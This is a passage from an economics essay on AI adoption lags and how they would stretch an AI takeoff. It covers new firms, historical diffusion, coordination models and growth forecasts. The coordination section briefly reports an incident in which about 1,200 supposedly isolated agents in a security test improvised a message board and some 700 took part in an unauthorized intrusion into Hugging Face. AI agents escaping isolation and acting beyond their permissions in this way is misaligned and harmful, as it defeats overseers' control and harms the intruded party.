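Most importantly, car makers could stop making cars, which left managers free to clear the factory floor and start again. American households went without new cars for more than three years. A hospital cannot send its patients away for six months while it reorganizes, and an insurer has to keep paying claims. Both must run the old process while they build the new one, with many of the same staff. This slows reorganization even if everyone involved wants it to succeed.

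Converting office work could take less than three years, because an insurer that rents AI needs no machine tools or new floor space. The aircraft makers' experience also suggests that firms can quickly abandon long-held objections when the reward is large enough. For an insurer, the nearest equivalent to a government order for thousands of bombers might be a rival that settles claims at a fraction of the cost, although the rival, unlike the government, would not pay for the insurer's conversion.

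## Whether new firms and AI itself can shorten the lag

An insurer that settles claims at a fraction of the usual cost may well be a new firm with no old claims department to reorganize. At existing firms, AI could shorten the lag by filling jobs as a remote employee would, or by planning and carrying out the reorganization itself. All three routes could save years, but customers, regulators and builders would still take time.

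### Firms with nothing to convert

Suppose new insurers built around AI hold 1 per cent of a market and double their share every year. The time they need to reach half the market is

years = log₂(50 / 1) ≈ 5.6

That is much faster than the roughly twenty years a typical factory took to adopt electricity. If their share doubles only every two years, they need about 11 years. Starting from 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent adds about three more doublings.

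Doubling gets harder as the new firms grow. To go from 25 to 50 per cent of the market in a year, they must win a quarter of all customers, which is impossible if only a fifth of households change insurer each year. If the new insurers win half of the customers who leave established ones and lose none of their own, they can double their share each year for four years, but they then slow down and take about nine years in all to reach half the market.

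New insurers also need a licence and enough capital to pay claims, and the capital required rises with every policy they sell. With few past claims to learn from, they may set prices badly. Customers find out whether an insurer pays fairly only when they make a claim, so trust builds slowly. In other industries the main obstacle is physical. A hospital designed around AI, for example, still needs a building, scanners and beds.

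New firms built around AI seem to organize themselves differently. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared such startups with others of the same age and industry. The study covered nearly 2,900 companies from the startup programme Y Combinator and tens of thousands of other venture-backed firms, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* The AI-based firms had 25 per cent fewer staff and flatter hierarchies, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 per cent lower. Investors valued them about the same as the others, so their value per employee was about a third higher.

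A high valuation may reflect enthusiasm about AI more than output, and having fewer staff does not always lower costs. In *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, Walker (2026) notes that AI-based startups spend as much as ever because AI usage fees replace wages. Kim and Koning find that these firms stay small mainly by building AI into what they sell. An established insurer that buys their products may still have to reorganize before it benefits. These studies do not measure how much of any established market the new firms have taken.

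### Seven-storey mills and square ones

French cotton spinning shows how long learning can take even when firms have no existing operations to convert. Before mechanization, people spun cotton at home. The new machines needed water power and close supervision, so their owners had to set up factories. Most of the owners whose backgrounds historians know had been traders, bankers or commercial employees, with no spinning business to protect.

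Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, compared 340 spinning mills in 1806 with 528 in 1840. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Average output per worker grew by about 2.4 per cent a year, mostly because very unproductive mills disappeared. Only about 5 per cent of the 1806 mills survived to 1840, compared with 38 per cent of metalworks, which had been organized as factories for centuries.

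Much of what owners had to learn was how to lay out a mill. Among 59 mills with surviving floor plans, those built before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged from long and narrow to square. Later mills typically had about three storeys and were half as wide as long. Owners also had to work out how to pay workers whose output depended on the whole production line, and French spinners went on strike over this in the 1820s and 1830s.

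In 1806, mills less than about three years old were 58 per cent more productive than older ones. Better machines do not seem to explain the gap, which hardly changed when Juhász and colleagues compared mills with the same types of machine. If running the machines had been the main difficulty, experienced mills should have done better. The newer mills had probably copied better designs. However, the surveys are 34 years apart, so they cannot show how quickly the improvement came.

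A forecast of decades of delay is probably too pessimistic for AI. A new insurer can rewrite a bad claims process, whereas a mill owner who chose the wrong shape of building was stuck with it. The best French mills were already good in 1806, and productivity among the best mills grew by only 1 per cent a year afterwards. Most of the delay therefore came from the time good methods took to spread, which should be shorter now.

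New firms still have to learn how to organize work around AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some firms received information about how others had done this. These firms found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the rest. Even young technology companies had therefore been missing opportunities that this information alone helped them find.

Methods also spread when people change jobs. After English engineers built a cotton mill in Toulouse, some of them went to work for other local owners and some set up their own mills. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) studied job records from more than 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. They found that firms became more productive after hiring AI staff from companies that had few layers of management and experimented quickly. Hiring AI staff from other companies brought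 little benefit. Established firms can therefore gain some of what new firms learn by hiring their staff, although most of this evidence predates language models.

### AI as a remote employee

Some researchers predict that AI systems will work as "drop-in remote workers", as a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs puts it. At an insurer, such a system would have an email account, use the company's existing software and ask a colleague when unsure. The insurer already knows how to take on a remote clerk, so it would not have to redesign anything. If a clerk costs $60,000 a year and AI could do the whole job for $10,000, the insurer would save five-sixths of the cost.

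This is a strong argument, because AI that takes over a whole job avoids the main problem with partial automation. The insurer would need to train only one copy, which could pass on what it learned to the others. But the AI has to work well from incomplete instructions, and the agents that guessed at missing rules in the tests described earlier did not.

One reply is that a million AI workers would differ from a million extra people. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe three differences:

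- **Supply.** Skilled people are scarce, which raises their pay. A firm can copy AI for the cost of the computing power.
- **Variety.** People have different strengths, so a team can cover its members' weaknesses. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and a second copy may miss the mistake that the first one made.
- **Independence.** AI agents can work directly with each other and form a firm of their own, while earlier machines had to operate inside firms run by people.

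Putting AI into jobs designed for people would therefore waste much of what it offers. After a storm, an insurer could run 1,000 AI claims assessors for an hour and then switch them off, but it would gain little if every claim still had to wait for one manager's approval. Using AI in existing jobs could still bring quick savings, much as the Taftville mill got cheaper power by connecting an electric motor to its old shafts. But the larger gains would require redesigning the work.

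### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also model when AI would replace whole organizations. They distinguish competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (how well workers work together as a firm grows).

In their example, every firm needs both coding and writing, and the weaker skill holds it back:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

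A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would outperform either of them alone but not the team, unless it was much better at coordination. Tests that compare AI with individuals can therefore exaggerate how close it is to replacing a department.

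Coordination determines how large a firm should be. With *m* workers and a coordination score of *c*,

output per worker = competence × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work. When *c* is below 1, the last term is the loss from having more colleagues to keep track of. Output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1:

| Coordination score | Most productive size of firm |
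|---|---|
| 0.75 (the example's coders and writers) | 6 workers |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 workers |
| 0.95 | 34 workers |
| 0.99 | 174 workers |
| 1 or more | No limit |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why competence and coordination have different effects. If AI becomes more competent than any person but coordinates no better, each copy produces more, but the best AI firms in the example still have only about seven copies. Once the AI's coordination score passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so one giant AI firm takes over any sufficiently large market, even if the AI is only modestly skilled at individual tasks.

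In one simulation, AI gradually replaces specialists inside firms that employ both. In another, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms when AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. The model has no adoption lag and compares economies in which every firm has already reorganized, so this drop is sudden relative to AI progress but not necessarily over time. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that regulation, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts could prevent the most extreme outcome.

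The model also suggests that some apparent lag may reflect the limits of AI rather than slow adjustment by firms. If AI can do each task in an insurer's claims department but cannot yet coordinate the whole process, the insurer still needs the department. That delay would end when AI improved, and the necessary gain in coordination might be too small to notice in ordinary tests.

Coordination among AI agents does appear to be lagging. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that output rises with the number of agents to the power of 0.48 to 0.68, so doubling the agents adds only about 40 to 60 per cent. These estimates understate the benefit of large teams, which also finish sooner. Imas and colleagues also cite an incident in July 2026 in which some 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a security test, improvised a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorized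 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents could evidently coordinate on a large scale, but an insurer could use that ability only if it could direct the agents.

### Using AI to reorganize the firm

AI could also do much of the reorganizing itself, but the evidence so far covers only parts of this work. Morgan Stanley launched an AI tool for its old software in January 2025. AI-Native Playbook's *The Machine* reports that by June the tool had reviewed nine million lines of code and saved about 280,000 hours. For roughly 15,000 developers, that is about 19 hours each, or perhaps 2 per cent of their working time over those months. Reviewing old code is only a first step towards replacing it.

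Running a business is harder. Imas and colleagues report that shops managed by AI did worse over time unless people built substantial supporting systems around them. Those trials date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Meyer writes in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* that AI agents at FazeShift, a startup Kim and Koning studied, do work for which the company never built a department. That is easier than taking over an existing department.

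Even excellent AI could speed up only part of a reorganization. Suppose an insurer's redesign takes 36 months, with one stage at a time. Analysis and software take 12 months, training takes six, reaching an agreement with staff takes six, waiting for the regulator takes six, and waiting for contracts with repair firms to expire takes six. If AI does the analysis and software ten times as fast and halves the training time, the total falls to about 22 months. Even if analysis, software and training took no time, the other three stages would still take 18 months. AI could help plan how to run those three at the same time, which would save another 12 months, but it could not make the contracts expire sooner.

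New firms avoid some of the delays that AI cannot shorten, and AI can shorten some that new firms still face:

| Cause of delay | Does a new firm avoid it? | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing old software and records | Yes | Yes, substantially |
| Working out a good process | No | Partly, since some flaws appear only with real customers |
| Training staff | Partly, as it has fewer people | Yes for desk-based study, less for practical experience |
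| Agreement from existing staff | Yes | Very little |
| Licences and legal approval | No | Only the preparation |
| Existing contracts | Its own, but not those that tie customers to rivals | Only the renegotiation |
| Buildings and equipment | No | The design, and construction once capable robots are common |
| Customers' trust | No | Very little |

Law may account for more of the remaining delay as AI improves. In a January 2026 post on Imas's blog *Ghosts of Electricity*, Imas and Andrey Fradkin argue that AI agents need legal clarity before they can deal with other businesses. If an insurer's agent agrees on a price with a builder's agent, both companies need to know whether the agreement binds them. A legislature could settle that quickly, but a firm cannot do so alone, however good its AI is.

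## How far adoption lags would stretch an AI takeoff

If AI went from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years, an average adoption lag of five years would stretch the economic side of the takeoff to about ten years, and an average lag of fifteen years would stretch it to about thirty. These figures come from a simple calculation whose least certain input is the lag.

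### Equal and unequal delays

Adoption lags can lengthen an AI takeoff only if they differ between tasks or firms. Suppose AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks at the start, and this share rises in a straight line to 100 per cent after three years, passing 90 per cent after 2.6 years. If every firm takes exactly five years to adopt AI for each task, the takeoff comes five years late but still lasts 2.6 years.

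Now suppose half of all firms need two years and the other half need eight. The average is still five years, but the economy passes 20 per cent when only the quick firms have started and doesn't reach 90 per cent until the slow ones have nearly finished.

| How firms' lags average five years | 20% automated after | 90% automated after | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm takes five years | 5.0 years | 7.6 years | 2.6 years |
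| Half take two years, half take eight | 2.8 years | 10.3 years | 7.5 years |
| Random waits averaging five years | 2.3 years | 12.8 years | 10.5 years |

In the last row, many firms adopt within a year or two, while one in twenty takes fifteen years or more.

Research on earlier technologies gives good reason to expect unequal lags. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) describes two kinds of explanation for why technologies spread gradually. One is that firms differ in size, ownership and staff skills, so a technology suits some of them sooner than others. The other is that firms respond to each other. Early adopters show the rest what works, but they also increase competition, which leaves less for latecomers to gain.

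Countries also adopt technology at different times. Latham-Proença's model has a fixed lag between the leading economies and the rest. Each country's takeoff could then be equally steep, but total world output would rise more gradually because the takeoffs would be staggered.

### Turning a lag into a growth rate

The random waits in the last row follow from one equation:

yearly change in automated share = (share AI can do − share already automated) / average lag

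With an average lag of five years, firms close the gap at a rate of one-fifth a year. Once AI can do everything, the unautomated share declines exponentially, like the share of waiting firms in the earlier reorganization formula. For average lags of about eight years or more, the time the automated share takes to rise from 20 to 90 per cent is the lag multiplied by ln 8 (about 2.1).

The growth rate also depends on how much output would rise. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that unlimited AI labour would raise output only about fourfold if the economy had no extra machinery and no better technology, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. The third column below spreads that fourfold rise evenly over the takeoff. All the growth rates are in addition to ordinary growth of about 2 per cent a year.

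| Average adoption lag | Time from 20% to 90% automated | Yearly growth, if output rises fourfold at an even pace | Growth in the best single year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 70% | – |
| 1 year | 3.1 years | 57% | 50% |
| 5 years | 10.5 years | 14% | 24% |
| 10 years | 20.8 years | 7% | 13% |
| 15 years | 31.2 years | 4.5% | 9% |
| 5 years at first, halving every three years | 4.1 years | 40% | 42% |
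| 15 years at first, halving every three years | 6.4 years | 24% | 22% |

The even pace is only a rule of thumb, because some of the fourfold rise comes before 20 per cent of tasks are automated and some after 90 per cent. The last column uses a formula that follows output along the way. It adds a fixed stock of machinery to Davidson's earlier formula for unlimited AI workers, 1/(1 − *x*)³, where *x* is the automated share:

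output compared with no automation = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *x*)^1.5)²

Output is then 1.4 times its original level at 20 per cent automation, 3.8 times at 90 per cent and 4 times at 100 per cent. It therefore rises only 2.8-fold during the period in the second column, so the best year can be slower than the even pace when lags are short. When lags are long, growth is uneven enough for the best year to be about twice as fast as the even pace.

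The fourfold limit is very uncertain. Davidson, summarizing the same research, puts it at about sixfold and calls his estimate of the bottleneck a "wild guess". A sixfold rise would increase the even-pace growth rates to 79, 19 and 6 per cent a year for lags of one, five and fifteen years. The limit also assumes that machinery and technology stay the same, which is reasonable over three years but not over thirty, so the rows with long lags leave out a good deal of growth from other sources.

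Davidson's full report calls a takeoff fast if world output doubles in a quarter of the time the previous doubling took, or less, and slow if it takes at least half as long. The most recent doubling in his data took 19 years. With a five-year lag, a fourfold rise in output means two doublings of about five years each, which is just short of fast. With a fifteen-year lag, each doubling takes nearly 16 years, a smaller change in doubling time than some in the twentieth century.

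### The shape of adoption

In the equation, firms adopt AI fastest when the gap between what it can do and what they use it for is widest, which here is after three years. Most technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The economist Zvi Griliches described this S-shaped pattern in 1957 for hybrid seed corn in the American Midwest.

If automation followed an S-curve that took the same 10.5 years to go from 20 to 90 per cent, it would take more than nine years to go from 1 to 20 per cent, and peak annual growth would be about 14 per cent instead of 24. A long, slow start would therefore be poor evidence that no takeoff was coming.

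Growth that comes only from adopting a technology also ends when adoption does. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while it was spreading, then left output per hour permanently higher but growing no faster than before. They contrast it with the dynamo and the microscope, which represent technologies with longer-lasting effects on growth. If AI is like the light bulb, the adoption lag determines the size and length of a temporary rise in growth. Rapid growth could continue after firms have caught up if AI also keeps producing new technology.

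### How much a shrinking lag would help

The last two rows of the table assume that AI gets easier to adopt as it improves. If a fifteen-year lag halves every three years, the takeoff shortens from 31 years to just over six. The halving matters more than the starting lag, since starting at five years instead of fifteen saves only about two more years.

The halving rate is invented, but it illustrates how fast delays would have to shrink for Davidson's argument to hold. AI could plausibly shorten some delays that quickly, but those caused by licensing and existing contracts would be much harder to reduce.

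A minimum lag would take away much of the benefit of AI speeding up its own adoption. If the lag halved every three years but could not fall below two years, the takeoff would still last about six and a half years. With a minimum of five years, it would last 10.6 years, almost as long as if the lag had been five years from the start. It is therefore most useful to know which delays AI can never remove and how long they last.

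### What average lag is realistic

The best-known estimates of adoption lags for earlier technologies are much longer than any lag in the table. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. The standard deviation was 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any one case. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 per cent.

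Lags have also become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster throughout the two centuries they studied, long before the internet. Fink and colleagues extended this work to 139 countries and 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. They found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The recent figure is probably somewhat too low, because a technology invented in 2005 has not existed long enough to show a forty-year lag.

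These figures all differ from the lag in the calculation because they run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. They include years when the technology was too poor or too expensive to be worth using, and they cover many countries that lacked the necessary roads or power lines. That makes them too long for AI, which reaches any firm with an internet connection at once. But a technology can arrive in a country long before most firms there use it, and the figures are too short because they leave out that later spread. Fink and colleagues measure intensity of use separately, and find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as rich ones.

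Current data on AI adoption provide a rough cross-check. In the American business survey from April 2026, 19.8 per cent of firms were using AI and 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months. If those expectations proved right, about 4 per cent of the firms not yet using AI would start in that half-year. If that rate never changed, these firms would wait an average of about 12 years to start.

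The true average could be shorter, because adoption usually accelerates in its early stages and large firms, which account for more of the work, are ahead. It could be longer, because the survey counts even very light use. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites a survey in which only about a third of respondents said their companies had begun to scale up their AI programmes, while most companies were still experimenting or running pilots.

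Some forecasts imply much shorter lags than this. Davidson guesses that deployment would take ten years to rise from 20 to more than 95 per cent, which corresponds to an average lag of about three and a half years in the calculation. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Even if the three-year capabilities takeoff had begun in mid-2026, reaching that level by the start of 2030 would require an average lag of only about three years.

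The three main lags in the table therefore rest on very different assumptions. A one-year lag would require nearly every firm to prioritize nearly every automatable task, which no evidence so far supports. Even a five-year lag assumes much faster adoption than in the past. A fifteen-year lag assumes that AI spreads no faster than the other technologies of this century, although it needs less new equipment than many of them.

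### When capability gets ahead of revenue

Slow adoption could also slow AI progress itself, which the calculation so far has treated as independent of adoption. Adoption lags would have little direct effect on the companies that develop AI and design chips, since they can use new models in their own work almost immediately. Davidson suggests that by the time AI can readily automate 20 per cent of tasks across the economy, it may already have automated 40 per cent of tasks in AI research and development. AI capabilities could therefore advance quickly while insurers and hospitals were still running pilots.

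Long adoption lags would make it hard for AI companies to recover the cost of their chips. Suppose they build enough data centres to do every cognitive task as soon as AI is able to, and the chips last five years. Customers would use 80 per cent of that capacity over the chips' lifetime if the average adoption lag was one year, 37 per cent if it was five years and 15 per cent if it was fifteen. Companies would lose a great deal of money unless they foresaw this and built far less.

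Adoption lags are already a problem for investors. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), an article about research by the finance professor Jessica Wachter, warns that justifying $1 trillion of AI spending may require productivity to nearly triple, and that the spending could otherwise become the largest misallocation of capital in history. Such a gain may be possible, but if firms took decades to adopt AI, chips bought now would wear out long before it arrived.

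The more AI progress depends on spending, the more a revenue shortage would slow it. Davidson's rough calculation, which ignores AI automation, has effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year in the longer run, with growth in worldwide chip spending contributing a factor of about 1.25. If slow adoption held that spending flat, better chips and algorithms would still double effective compute every year, and his estimate of the time needed to cross a 10,000-fold gap would rise from eight years to about ten.

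This delay is modest compared with the same lag's effect on output. It would be longer if falling revenue also cut research budgets, or if investors lost confidence and spending on chips collapsed.

Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* similarly expects automation to raise GDP by less than Davidson's model implies, perhaps 1.5-fold where the model has a doubling, which would leave less money to invest in AI. Davidson replied that investors could put a larger share of GDP into AI even if GDP grew slowly, and Kannegieter agreed that this was a factor. AI investment has recently surged while most firms still use AI very little, which supports Davidson's point.

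Kannegieter's best-known number, a five-year delay in full automation from 2040 to 2045, comes from assuming that many researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work, not from adoption lags. One reader of the review found that the same change added only two or three years with other settings. Another raised a more relevant risk, that the owners of recently built factories and offices might join displaced workers in lobbying against automation. Their lobbying could lengthen the adoption lag at a time when AI was making it easier to shorten.

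Faster research might not make up for slow adoption elsewhere. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI's contribution to new ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical work still holds research back. They call this a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

### How long forecasters expect it to take

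In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because people and institutions change slowly however fast the technology improves. In the calculation, an average lag of ten to fifteen years would produce a takeoff lasting decades. Their view fits the record of earlier technologies, but some of those delays had causes that matter much less for software.

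Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They note that even 4.7 per cent a year would double income in 15 years, while 16.6 per cent would multiply it by ten.

They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase adapted from Milton Friedman. The variation matters as much as the length because unequal lags make a takeoff more gradual. They also suggest that people who predict explosive growth may be extrapolating from their own surroundings. AI researchers, for example, work in the industry with perhaps the shortest adoption lag.

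Adoption lags alone would probably not keep growth as low as the baseline. If ordinary growth continued at 2 per cent, AI could add only about 2.5 points a year without exceeding the baseline, so a fourfold rise would have to be spread over 56 years. That would require an average adoption lag of about 27 years, far longer than for other recent technologies.

Moll and Imas do not rely on lags alone, however. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

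- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on the goods and services that AI automates
- enough buyers for the extra output, and firms willing to invest in producing it
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value
- explosive technological progress from automated research

This is a strong reason to doubt a forecast of 30 per cent growth, but the list may make double-digit growth seem more fragile than it is. Automation does not have to be nearly instant, for example, because the calculation still gives growth of 14 per cent a year with a five-year lag and no improvement in technology. The condition about spending may be harder to meet, because people may want more of what AI cannot provide, such as care from another person or a house in a particular place.

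The estimate from RAND, a research institute, falls between the two sides. In its growth model for 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to ordinary growth of 2 per cent, that would make 5.8 per cent, which is slightly above Moll and Imas's range and well short of explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the case for explosive growth, which they define as about ten times the historical rate, or 30 per cent a year. They give three main reasons. AI workers can be copied, so a larger economy can produce more of them and grow faster still. The number of AI workers could also rise very quickly. Finally, automating many tasks in a short period would itself cause a large jump in output.

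Slow adoption undermines the last of these reasons most directly, because it spreads the same jump over many years. It only delays the other two, because the remaining human tasks stop limiting output once firms automate them. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including the pace of automation, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. That conclusion seems right, but it leaves largely open when such growth would begin.

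The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls their paper a useful thought experiment but methodologically limited. It notes that growth of 30 per cent a year would double the world economy every two to three years, which no country has managed even while catching up with richer ones. This precedent is weaker evidence against such growth than it looks, because no earlier country could copy its workers the way AI systems can be copied.

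Potlogea and Ho found that with GATE's default settings, growth passes 30 per cent only when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. In the calculation, the economy would reach that range two to three years after the capabilities takeoff begins if the average lag is one year, five to seven years after if it is five years, and 12 to 19 years after if it is 15 years. Growth at that point would probably also be lower than in GATE, because part of GATE's growth comes from the speed of automation, which the lags would reduce.

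Some of the people in this debate have bet on the outcome. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho if American GDP per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033, and lose $60,000 if it doesn't. At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to make money if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent, so they could take the bet without thinking such growth likely.

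With an average lag of fifteen years, MacAskill's side would lose however quickly AI improved, because annual growth would peak at only about 11 per cent, including ordinary growth. With a lag of five years, his side could win if AI became able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks by about 2031. But if adoption followed the S-curve described earlier, the fastest year would come more than 13 years after firms had automated their first 1 per cent of tasks. That would probably be too late for the bet, even if explosive growth eventually arrived.
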